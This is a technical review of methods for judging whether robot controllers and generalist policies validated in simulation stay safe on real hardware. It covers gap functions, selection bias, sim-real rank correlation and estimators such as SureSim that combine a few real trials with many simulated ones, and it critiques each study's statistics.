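The papers on simulation-gap functions instead use a detailed second simulator to test whether a controller works there once its design allows for the measured one-step error. The program SCOTS searches a grid of states for a controller that meets the requirement under every disturbance within the gap function. The papers compare this controller with one that SCOTS designs for the plain model.

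In 2024, Sangeerth and colleagues tried this on a pendulum in PyBullet, whose angle had to stay between 0 and 0.2 radians. The controller for the plain model let the angle leave that range, and the one that allowed for the gap kept it inside. However, the second controller accepted fewer starting states, and the two runs started from different ones. Sangeerth and colleagues explain that both controllers would have kept the pendulum in range from a state that both accept. The gap function therefore helps by ruling out starting states from which the pendulum can't be kept in range. Similarly, a TurtleBot in Gazebo hit an obstacle with the plain controller and reached its target with the one that allowed for the gap.

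Sangeerth and Jagtap found the same pattern in 2025 using a neural gap function. Their Mecanum robot, which can drive sideways, hit an obstacle in Gazebo until its controller accounted for the gap. A pendulum with a tighter speed limit left the permitted range of angles when its controller ignored the gap, but stayed within that range when the controller accounted for it.

These comparisons rest on single plotted runs, which can establish little. In 2026, Sangeerth and colleagues reported that a TurtleBot controller based on the 2024 design collided in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs. A controller with that failure rate passes a single test 95.6% of the time, so the success in 2024 was likely even though the controller was unsafe.

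With a stochastic gap function, the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the run-count rule, its failure probability from that starting state is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Unlike the paper's guarantee, this bound applies to individual runs.

The improvement may come simply from a larger margin, since the allowance for position error in each step rose from about 0.063 to 0.112. Repeating the test with the old deterministic gap function enlarged to 0.112 would check this.

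The 2026 pendulum result is weaker. In PyBullet, a controller based on the deterministic gap function broke the speed limit, while the new controller kept the average of 1,000 runs within it. The paper doesn't report the individual runs, so the failure rate is unknown.

The printed gap functions also raise doubts about what these trials tested. With the 2024 pendulum values, as with the 2026 TurtleBot values, the permitted disturbance is stronger than the motor, so SCOTS should have found no controller. The function allows a speed error of at least 0.045 per step throughout the safe range, while the motor can change the speed by at most 0.018. The Mecanum values are barely workable, since the robot can move 0.3 per step and the permitted disturbance is between about 0.20 and 0.31. The trials are good evidence that extra margin helps, but they don't strongly support the guarantees as printed.

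### Errors that both simulators share

A comparison between simulators can show whether a bound holds for that pair and how loose it is. It provides much less evidence about the physical machine. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, review 235 studies and distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to produce failures that occur in reality, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't. They also cite evidence that results for the same driving system differ between simulators and, in some simulators, even between runs.

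A second simulator is most useful for identifying false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends repeating every failure in another simulator, because some failures occur in only one. In its experiments, the Udacity driving simulator produced many such failures, possibly because its simulated vehicle handles differently. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) ran a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized the failures that occurred in both. Together, the two simulators predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular system, better than either did alone. Because the digital twin is also a simulation, this too is a result about transfer between simulators.

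False confidence is harder to detect, since two simulators can give the same wrong result when both omit the same effect. Any two LiDAR simulators without reflections would show all six corridor controllers to be safe. The learned model avoids this error because the team trained it on real scans, but only for the hallway where those scans were recorded.

All three versions of the car also share one model of its motion, so none of the 900,000 runs includes tyre slip or a delay in the steering motor. The underwater vehicle has a similar limitation, because its linear model is a simplified copy of the physics engine. The linear model and the engine agree closely on the ranking, which shows that the linear model approximates the engine well. But any current or thruster fault missing from the engine is also missing from the linear model.

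## Tests of controllers on physical robots

Only tests on the physical robot can reveal effects that every simulator leaves out. But hardware runs are slow, and many studies include only a few dozen per controller, which limits what they can establish about risk.

### The car in the real corridor

For a 2020 conference paper, Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve neural networks to steer the car, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3. Using their verification tool, they proved ten of the twelve safe in the model. Each network then drove the physical car for ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten more in the unaltered corridor.

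The proofs guarantee that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls, but the hardware tests recorded only whether it hit a wall, a much easier requirement. Even so, with the ten verified networks, the car crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the metal covered and in 36 of 100 with it uncovered. With the two unverified networks, it crashed in 1 of 20 and 12 of 20 runs, respectively.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in the covered corridor. The verified networks mostly drove safely there, but so did the other two networks. The safe driving is more likely due to the covered corridor's resemblance to the model, in which both kinds of network drive reasonably well.

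The difficulty of a proof might be more informative than whether it succeeded. The car can start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, which the tool divides into half-centimetre pieces and checks one by one. If a proof fails, the tool tries narrower pieces. A network that needs narrow pieces reacts strongly to small changes in its readings.

| Networks | Safe runs, metal covered | Safe runs, metal uncovered |
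|---|---|---|
| Proved with half-centimetre pieces (7) | 64 of 70 (91%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
| Proved only with narrower pieces (3) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Not proved (2) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All trained with DDPG (6) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| All trained with TD3 (6) | 55 of 60 (92%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The easily verified networks did better with the metal uncovered, but six of the seven were trained with TD3. The seventh was trained with DDPG and was safe in only 2 of its 10 runs, while the other five DDPG networks were safe in 20 of 50. The training algorithm could therefore explain the whole difference.

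With the metal covered, four of the twelve networks had perfect records. If all twelve had the same 91% chance of a safe run, four or five would be expected to have perfect records by luck, so these scores don't show which networks are better. With the metal uncovered, the scores ranged from 0 to 9 out of 10, far too widely to be explained by luck. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.27, even though both come from the same car in the same hallway.

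With the car standing still in a known position, more than 90% of the LiDAR readings from rays that came back normally were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. To reproduce the crashes, the team removed five random rays around the turn and simulated four of the networks again. The networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, and in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten real runs with the metal uncovered. The simulation put the networks in the right order, but the team designed this fault after seeing scans from real crashes, so the match explains the crashes and doesn't test a prediction.

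Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that withstood the fault. The six controllers that Cleaveland and colleagues tested in 2022 were also unsafe with simulated LiDAR faults.

### Fifty runs without a failure

Akella and colleagues, also in 2022, first measured one-step errors on hardware and then built those errors into their simulated tests. The Robotarium gap of 0.198 came from 600 samples. For the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough to bound at least 97% of new errors with 95% confidence.

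The Robotarium gap of 0.198, which mixes metres with radians, is surprisingly large in either unit. In one step of 0.033 seconds, a robot with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second advances at most 0.0066 metres, a thirtieth of the gap, and turns at most 0.104 radians. A robot that stood still would therefore differ from the model by at most about 0.104, and the measured gap is almost twice that. The robot may have been still turning the other way from its previous command. Or the figure may be an error per second, since 0.198 metres per second over one step is 0.0065 metres, almost exactly the distance a robot covers in one step at full speed.

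The simulated tests probably did not use disturbances as large as the printed values. Random draws from a ball of radius 0.198 would typically shift the robot by about 9 centimetres along each axis at every step. A controller that can correct less than one centimetre per step could not steer the robot between obstacles on a grid of 40-centimetre cells.

The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further hardware runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the quadruped. Obstacle and goal layouts were random, and three other robots moved around the Robotarium during each run. Nobody had tuned the controllers on the hardware, so these runs are a fair test.

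The hardware runs are also a small sample. At 95% confidence, 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, and 10 runs with a rate of up to 25.9%. A quadruped controller that failed in one run out of five would complete ten runs without a failure 11% of the time. The simulated check had put the failure rate at 1% or less, and confirming that on hardware at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. Akella and colleagues also didn't run any controller that had failed the simulated check, so the results can't show whether the check filters out bad controllers.

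More whole runs may have been feasible on the Robotarium. The team collected 2,400 error samples there, holding each command for 50 steps, which took 66 minutes. Simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps, so 600 whole runs would have fit in the same driving time, not counting the time to set up each layout. Sampling saves much more on the quadruped, where the 100 samples took as much commanded walking as five runs.

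### Looking for the cause on an octorotor

In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) tried to identify which modelling error was responsible for any drop in performance when a controller moved from simulation to an octorotor, a drone with eight propellers. A neural network trained in simulation adjusted the drone's velocity commands by up to 1 metre per second to counteract wind. The team flew a short route four times and a longer route once, estimated the wind, and repeated the routes in simulation.

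On the short route, the real drone was on average 1.18 metres from its planned line, compared with 0.49 metres in simulation. On the longer route, the averages were 1.29 and 0.54 metres. The increase is about 140% on both routes, though Coursey and colleagues describe it as around 100%.

They suggest that the transfer may still be good enough, because the average deviation stayed below the 2-metre limit used in simulation and no flight strayed more than 5 metres. But safety depends on the largest deviation during a flight. On the four short flights this averaged 4.62 metres, so with none above 5 metres, each must have reached at least 3.47 metres. The long flight came within about a centimetre of the 5-metre limit. All five real flights therefore broke the 2-metre limit, whereas in simulation the short flights stayed within it and the long one exceeded it by 4 centimetres. Five flights without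 a violation of the 5-metre limit are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

To find the cause, the team compared the real and simulated distributions of each measurement and found a clear difference in the drone's heading. The simulated drone always faced the same way, but the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. The team also trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct measurements from simulated flights, so that it would make large errors on unfamiliar data. Its errors were largest when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one, and were much smaller when the team left out the heading and its rate of change.

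This identifies a difference between the two systems but doesn't prove that the difference caused the extra deviation. Coursey and colleagues note that the drone did not stray significantly even when flying south. The real drone was also a different model from the simulated one and ran different low-level control software. Simulating a drone that turns towards its waypoints would be an easy way to isolate the effect of the heading. The team proposed either holding the real drone's heading fixed or extending the controller to handle turning, but had not flown either version.

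### Why the best simulated controller is overrated

Engineers usually run the robot with the controller that did best in simulation. That controller may have come first partly because its simulated runs were lucky or because it exploits a mistake in the simulator, and neither advantage carries over to the hardware.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2019, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator with uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, that follow a known distribution. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected reward of controller $\theta$ with parameters $\xi$, and $J(\theta)$ its average over the distribution. Training uses only $n$ sampled sets of parameters and maximises

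$$\hat J_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\xi_i).$$

The bias is

$$b=\mathbb E\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta J(\theta)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The bias $b$ can't be negative, because the highest score on any sample is at least that of the truly best controller $\theta^*$, whose sample score $\hat J_n(\theta^*)$ equals $J(\theta^*)$ on average. The drop from the chosen controller's sample score to its true average is usually larger than $b$, because that controller is generally not $\theta^*$ and has a lower true average. Sampling more sets of parameters reduces the bias or leaves it unchanged.

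The bias can't be calculated directly because the true optimum is unknown. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far a candidate $\theta_c$ falls short of that optimum. The true shortfall and its estimate are

$$G(\theta_c)=\max_\theta J(\theta)-J(\theta_c),\qquad \hat G_n(\theta_c)=\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)-\hat J_n(\theta_c).$$

If the candidate was not trained on the $n$ sampled simulators, the average of $\hat G_n$ is exactly $G+b$. Neither $G$ nor $b$ can be negative, so a small average means both are small.

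Their algorithm, SPOTA, trains a candidate controller on one set of random simulators and several reference controllers on fresh sets. It then compares the candidate with each reference on the reference's own training simulators, using the same starting states and noise for both. This favors the reference, so the estimate of the candidate's shortfall is conservative. SPOTA resamples the differences to get an approximate upper confidence bound on the average shortfall, and if the bound is above a chosen threshold, it starts again with more simulators. The method's weakness is that reinforcement learning may not reach the maximum in $\hat G_n$, which requires the best controller for each set, and a poor reference makes the candidate look better than it is.

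Muratore and colleagues tested controllers on two physical machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. A controller trained on a single simulator with the standard algorithm PPO solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware it failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Controllers trained on randomised simulators mostly transferred, including those from EPOpt, an existing method that does not use the new estimator. The experiments are therefore good evidence for randomising the simulator, but they provide little evidence about whether the estimate of the shortfall is accurate.

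The estimate also assumes that the distribution of simulators covers the real machine. All the controllers lost more performance on the cart than on the plate, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear, whose effects the simulator left out. The bias in the formula does not include errors of that kind.

### Choosing one of ten

Suppose ten controllers for the car all have a true average margin of 10 centimetres, and simulation estimates each margin with a standard error of 2 centimetres. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates will on average be 13.1 centimetres, which is 1.54 standard errors too high. Four times as many simulation runs would reduce this overestimate from 3.1 centimetres to 1.5.

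Extra runs don't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator misjudges each controller by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, it overstates the winner's margin by 7.7 centimetres on average, even after unlimited runs. The overstatement is smaller when the controllers' true margins differ, because the winner is then more likely to be a good one. If the true margins also have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the average overstatement is 5.4 centimetres.

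Statistical bounds on risk have the same problem. An engineer might test each of the ten controllers in 29 simulated runs and accept any controller with no failures, since 29 runs without a failure certify a 90% success rate with 95% confidence. A controller that fails slightly more than 10% of the time passes this test with probability 4.7%. If all ten are that bad, the probability that at least one passes is 38%.

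Vincent and colleagues prove that choosing the lowest of $m$ bounds, each with confidence $1-\delta$, leaves a confidence of at least $(1-\delta)^m$. For ten controllers and 95% confidence, this is 60%. Confidence falls to this minimum when all the controllers are equally good and stays at 95% when their costs never overlap. The correction described earlier lowers the error rate of each bound to 0.51%, which raises the number of runs required per controller from 29 to 51. If the controllers share random seeds, their results are no longer independent and the error rate must be 0.05 divided by ten, or 0.5%, which also requires 51 runs per controller.

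Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain density and friction. They chose among 20 plans, running each one 30 times, and aimed for bounds that hold 80% of the time. Across 500 repetitions, the corrected bounds met that target, but the uncorrected ones did not.

Testing the winner again can take fewer runs than applying the correction. The ten controllers need 510 runs with the correction, but the engineer could instead use 290 runs to choose a controller and another 29 to certify it, for a total of 319. The second test needs no correction because its runs weren't used to choose the controller. However, if the winner fails and the engineer moves on to the runner-up, selection must be corrected for again.

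Neither the correction nor a second round of simulation removes the simulator's errors. Fresh runs on the real robot avoid both problems, which makes the 50 successful runs by Akella and colleagues valuable despite their small number.

### Rankings in simulation and reality

Many recent comparisons concern generalist policies, which are large neural networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Laboratories produce many versions and want to find the best one without testing them all on robots.

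*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulators from short videos of real scenes. It compares four policies in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores within a scene averaged 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. A single correlation across four policies is weak evidence, because unrelated, normally distributed scores would reach 0.81 about one time in ten. The agreement across all six scenes is more convincing. On LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies succeeded 90–95% of the time, although they ranged from weak to strong on the real robot.

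Another approach replaces the physics engine with a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used Google DeepMind's Veo model to rank eight policies. The ranking was accurate when checked against more than 1,600 real trials. Jain and colleagues used an open video model, Ctrl-World, which often hallucinated when the robot touched objects and ranked some policies wrongly.

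Results published in 2026 are also mostly good. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world trials, and the agreement improved with more simulated trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between real and simulated success rates on three tasks.

Some simulators predict real performance much better than others. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and in 1,115 real runs. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. For VLA-Arena, the correlation was perfect when the test changed the wording of the instructions and zero when it changed how the scene looked.

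Training the policies briefly on REALM data raised REALM's average rank correlation to 0.875. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team picked REALM as the best of three simulators and apparently measured the improvement against the same real results used to pick it. Jain and colleagues also found that a little training on simulated data improved the agreement but too much reduced it. Because this training changes the policy, a failure rate measured on the adapted version may not apply to the original.

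Some of the checks are very small. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) states that accurately recreating its simulated scenes in the real world is very difficult, and it compares only three policies on one task. Two succeeded and one failed in both settings.

### From rank to risk

Even if a simulator ranks controllers perfectly, the ranking doesn't limit how often any of them fails on a real robot. Suppose four controllers fail in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of real ones. The rank correlation and the ordinary correlation are both 1, and the mean maximum rank violation is zero, but every controller fails ten times as often in real runs as in simulated ones.

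The success rates predicted in the Veo results were lower than the real ones, which is the safer direction for an error. An engineer can't count on that with another simulator or set of tasks. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates separately from the correlation. In the example with four controllers, this difference is 22.5 percentage points. But an average can mislead, because an overestimate for one controller can cancel an underestimate for another.

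Success rates also don't measure how bad the failures are. Two policies may both fail in 5% of runs, one by dropping a sponge and the other by hitting someone's hand. Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour by adding hazards to the simulated scenes. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The same behaviour occurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props. If such a search found no dangerous behaviour, the policy could still be unsafe.

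Earlier tests can give a rough bound on the gap between a new controller's simulated and real failure rates if the controller resembles those already tested. Suppose an engineer has measured this gap for eight controllers. If a ninth comes from the same source, the probability that its gap is larger than all eight is at most one in nine. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 19 earlier controllers. The argument fails if the engineer picks the new controller for its high simulated score, because that selection favours controllers that perform better in simulation than on the robot.

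The real runs used to rank controllers can bound a controller's risk directly, but there are usually too few for a tight bound. If a policy succeeded in all 20 of its real runs in one of the PolaRiS scenes, its failure rate there could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence.

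## Combining many simulations with a few real trials

Several recent methods combine a few real runs with thousands of simulated ones. Typically, the engineer runs the same few scenes on the robot and in the simulator, measures the simulator's error, and uses it to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations. These methods don't require an accurate simulator or an assumed limit on the distribution shift, but they save more real trials when the simulator predicts individual outcomes well.

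### Correcting the simulated average

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robot arms with a method called SureSim. SureSim is a form of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023 to combine a few measured labels with many machine-learning predictions. In astronomy, for example, people classify a limited number of galaxy images by hand and a computer-vision model classifies the rest.

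Each real scene, such as a certain object at a certain place on the table, gets a simulated copy. Let $Y_i$ be the policy's score in real scene $i$, between 0 and 1, and $G_i$ its score in the copy. With $n$ paired scenes and $N$ further simulated ones, the estimate of the average real score is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}G_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-G_i),$$

the simulated average plus the average real-minus-simulated difference. If both sets of scenes come from the same distribution, the simulated average has expectation $\mathbb E[G]$ and the correction has expectation $\mathbb E[Y]-\mathbb E[G]$. Their sum has expectation $\mathbb E[Y]$, however biased the simulator is.

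The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-G)}{n}.$$

More simulation shrinks only the part that depends on $N$. With unlimited simulation, the method needs fewer real trials than a plain average of real scores only if $\mathrm{Var}(Y-G)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the variance of a single real score.

One way to get a confidence interval is to compute separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction, then add them. For 90% confidence, Badithela and colleagues allow an error rate of about 9% for the correction and 1% for the simulated average. Their main version, which usually gives a tighter interval, combines the simulated score and the correction into one number per scene and computes a single interval.

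Both versions use an interval method that assumes nothing about the distribution except its lowest and highest possible values. For each candidate value of the mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true mean is different, at odds that are fair if the candidate is correct. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units, so the interval excludes every candidate against which the gambler reaches ten units.

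### Agreement scene by scene

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of real scenes and 80% of simulated ones, and the two outcomes agree in 80% of scenes. The simulator is therefore too optimistic in 15% of scenes and too pessimistic in 5%. The difference $Y-G$ between the real and simulated outcomes has an average of −0.10 and a variance of $0.20-0.10^2=0.19$, compared with $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ for the real outcomes alone. Even with unlimited simulation, the engineer needs only about 10% fewer real trials.

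The table compares this simulator with three others for the same robot. The last column shows how many real trials, combined with each simulator, match the precision of 100 real trials alone.

| Simulator | Simulated success | Agreement | Variance of the difference | Real trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic on average | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 90 |
| Correct on average | 70% | 80% | 0.20 | 95 |
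| Correct on average, unrelated to real outcomes | 70% | 58% | 0.42 | 200 |
| Wrong only when it reports a false success | 80% | 90% | 0.09 | 43 |

It matters more that a simulator agrees with reality in each scene than that its average matches. The simulator with unrelated outcomes has the right success rate, but using it doubles the number of real trials needed. With graded scores, a simulator that was always exactly 0.2 too high would be ideal, because the difference between simulated and real scores would never vary.

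A good policy makes it harder for simulations to reduce the number of real trials needed. If a robot succeeds in 95% of real scenes, the variance is only 0.0475, and a simulator with the correct average has to match the real outcome in more than 95% of scenes to save any trials. A simulator that always reported success would match the real outcome in 95% of scenes without saving any trials.

Chance also limits the savings, because the method gains only from differences between scenes that the simulator can predict. If every scene has the same 70% chance of success, even a perfect simulator can't predict which trials will fail. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene would then prevent the doubling in the table, but it wouldn't produce any savings.

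### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,100 objects from an existing simulation library. They evaluated two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second was $\pi_0$, a generalist policy that they had trained further on seven objects. The scoring gave partial credit for grasping the object.

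To reduce the effect of chance, the team used the same random seeds in both systems and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different points near each real starting position. Each test below used 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence level.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Variance, real score | Variance, difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
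| $\pi_0$, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easy positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, each trial is the average of five attempts with an object, so 60 trials took 300 physical attempts. With 700 additional simulations, the interval's average width fell from 0.187 to 0.160.

The savings estimated from the variances are larger, about 48% for the tomato policy and 35% for $\pi_0$. Some of these savings are probably lost because the interval has to allow for differences from −1 to 1, twice the range of the scores.

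In the case with no saving, $\pi_0$ had an average real score of 0.98. Its real scores barely varied between scenes, and the simulator didn't predict the small differences. Using the simulated scores doubled the variance, so more simulation could not help. An engineer may not know this in advance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials. SureSim has a cautious variant that assigns three quarters of the allowed error rate to the combined interval and a quarter to an ordinary interval from the real trials.

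A weakness of these tests is that the additional objects came from a different library than the real ones, although the proof requires both to come from the same distribution. With four starting positions, $\pi_0$ averaged 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the additional objects. The estimator therefore gives about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. The correction can't remove this error because it compares real and simulated scores only on the paired objects.

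Simpler methods can also save hardware trials without simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a reduction of about 45% from a test that compares policies on graded scores and stops as soon as the result is clear. SureSim estimates the performance of a single policy, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that such methods do not address comparisons between two policies.

### Control variates in automated driving

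SureSim subtracts the whole simulated score from the real one. The older method of control variates subtracts only a fraction $\beta$ of it, chosen to minimise the variance. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to evaluate automated driving. With the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. In the example with 80% agreement, $\rho$ is 0.49 and the best $\beta$ is 0.56 with unlimited simulation. The variance per trial falls to 0.16, so the saving rises from 10% to 24%. If the correlation is zero, the best $\beta$ is also zero, and the simulator does no harm.

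In one test, Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real events with simulated copies and 781 additional simulated events. Simulation reduced the variance by 82.9%, giving the same precision as 807 real events without simulation. The formula limits the reduction to 85% for that many additional events, even with a perfect simulator. In three similar tests, the variance fell by 69.5–81.7%.

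The correlations in these tests were above 0.9. One likely reason is that the simulator reconstructs each scene from a recording of the real drive, so the surrounding traffic is largely the same. For a quadruped robot, however, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

For the quadruped, Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, because fitting the model used 40 or 50 of the 200 real trials. They write that matching this without simulation would have required 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the trials used for fitting. The printed variances imply about 6% more tests.

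Badithela and colleagues object that the intervals in *Sim2Val* rely on an estimated variance, which may be too low in a small sample. In their test between two simulators, the share of intervals that contained the true mean sometimes fell as they added simulations. SureSim's guarantee holds for any sample size, so its intervals are safer for certification, though they may be wider.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) is a later method that does not need paired scenes. It trains a neural network on data from simulators, other regions or earlier policies to predict the score from features of the scene. It then corrects the network's average prediction with real results, as SureSim does. Biased training data don't bias the estimate, but the scenes used in the estimate itself must come from deployment conditions.

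For a driving policy trained in the United States and tested on recordings from Germany, X4Val reduced the variance by 15–20% compared with using the German results alone. For a new version of a policy, data from five earlier versions helped reduce it by 38.4%, though a detailed simulation stood in for real driving in that study. X4Val also reduced the variance for a physical robot arm stacking blocks, using 100 real trials, 5,000 simulated trials and 200 photographs of starting scenes.

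### Betting on the next trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, average only real scores but give them unequal weights. Before each trial, a group of simulators predicts whether the score will be above or below the current estimate $\tau_{t-1}$. The size of the bet on this prediction becomes the weight of the trial:

$$b_t=\min\!\left(1,\ \kappa\,\frac{|m_t-\tau_{t-1}|}{v_t}\right),\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{\sum_t b_t y_t}{\sum_t b_t}.$$

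Here $y_t$ is the real score, $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the mean and variance that the simulators predict, and $\kappa$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that limits the bets. The formula follows Kelly's rule for gamblers, which is to bet more when the advantage is large and the uncertainty small. Simulators that predicted earlier real scores well have more influence on $m_t$ and $v_t$.

Let $w_t$ be the weights after scaling them to add up to one. According to the paper's main theorem, the weighted average has a smaller mean squared error than a plain average of $n$ trials if and only if

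$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2\;>\;\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\beta(w_t)\Big]^2 .$$

The left side is the reduction in variance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a real score and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance given the weight. The right side is the squared bias, where $\beta(w)$ is the average score of trials with weight $w$ minus the true mean. Bias therefore arises if, for example, successes tend to get more weight than failures.

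This condition is hard to satisfy. If the trials are independent draws from one distribution and the weights don't depend on the outcomes, every $\sigma_t^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, and equal weights give the lowest variance. Weighting two trials 70 to 30, for example, raises the variance by 16%. Any improvement must therefore come from weights that depend on the outcomes.

The weight of each trial depends on the current estimate. Suppose the simulators predict a mean of 0.8 with a variance of 0.16, and $\kappa=1$. A trial gets a weight of 0.31 if the current estimate is 0.75, but only 0.06 if it is 0.79. Trials therefore move the estimate readily when it is far from the simulators' prediction and hardly at all when it is close. In effect, the method pulls the estimate towards the prediction, which helps if the prediction is nearly right and causes bias if it is wrong.

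Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator can be "wrong but informative" because its value depends on how well it predicts scores, not on how closely it reproduces the robot. The formula supports a limited version of this claim, in which the simulators can have the wrong physics but some of them have to predict roughly the right average score. The ideal version of the method, which did best in the experiments, uses the true mean in place of $m_t$, but an engineer who knew the true mean wouldn't need any trials.

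In the one physical experiment, a small SO-ARM101 robot arm moved a bucket 102 millimetres, and a motion-capture system measured how far the bucket landed from the target. The "simulators" were sets of artificial probability distributions with no physics. Most of these sets gave better estimates than a plain average, especially in the later trials, but a deliberately skewed set did not. The evidence is thin because the 90 tests were overlapping windows of 30 trials from a single series of 119, which is long enough for only about four non-overlapping windows.

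A second experiment tested a Unitree G1 humanoid on following speed commands, using one setting of the MuJoCo simulator in place of the real robot. A group of ten simulators with randomised physical parameters started poorly but did better than the artificial distributions in later rounds.

The team also ran its own version of SureSim on this task. With 30 paired trials and 20 additional simulations, this version did worse than a plain average, but with 3,200 additional simulations it did about as well as the betting methods. The poor result seems to come mostly from the small number of simulations, which is easy to increase.

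The betting method gives an estimate without a confidence interval. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, add one by letting the simulators choose the bets of the imaginary gambler described earlier. After $n$ trials, the gambler's money against a candidate mean $\mu_0$ is

$$E_n(\mu_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-\mu_0)\big),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on the simulators and earlier trials. If $\mu_0$ is the true mean, each factor equals one on average, whatever the bet. Bad simulators therefore make the interval wider but never invalid, and the engineer can stop after any number of trials. Chen and Weng have so far released only synthetic examples.

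### Choosing which real trials to run

An engineer can also reduce the number of trials needed by choosing them well. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this without a simulator. It fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score for every combination of object position, table height and camera position. After 30 random trials, the method repeatedly picks the combination whose result should be most informative about the others.

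To check the method, the team tested $\pi_0$ on a UR5e arm in all 2,331 feasible combinations across three tasks, which took about a minute each. They then used the recorded results to replay how the method would select trials. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically matched the best accuracy of random testing using 20 to 40 fewer trials.

The result is a map of where the policy does well or badly, which is useful for finding weaknesses. It doesn't give a guarantee about the policy's average performance, because the plain average of deliberately chosen trials can be biased and the run-count rule doesn't apply to them.

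Selecting scenes at random with unequal but known probabilities avoids this problem. If scene $i$ has probability $p_i$ of getting a real trial, dividing its real-minus-simulated difference by $p_i$ keeps the correction unbiased. Badithela and colleagues suggest a related extension, which is to run more real trials where the gap is large.

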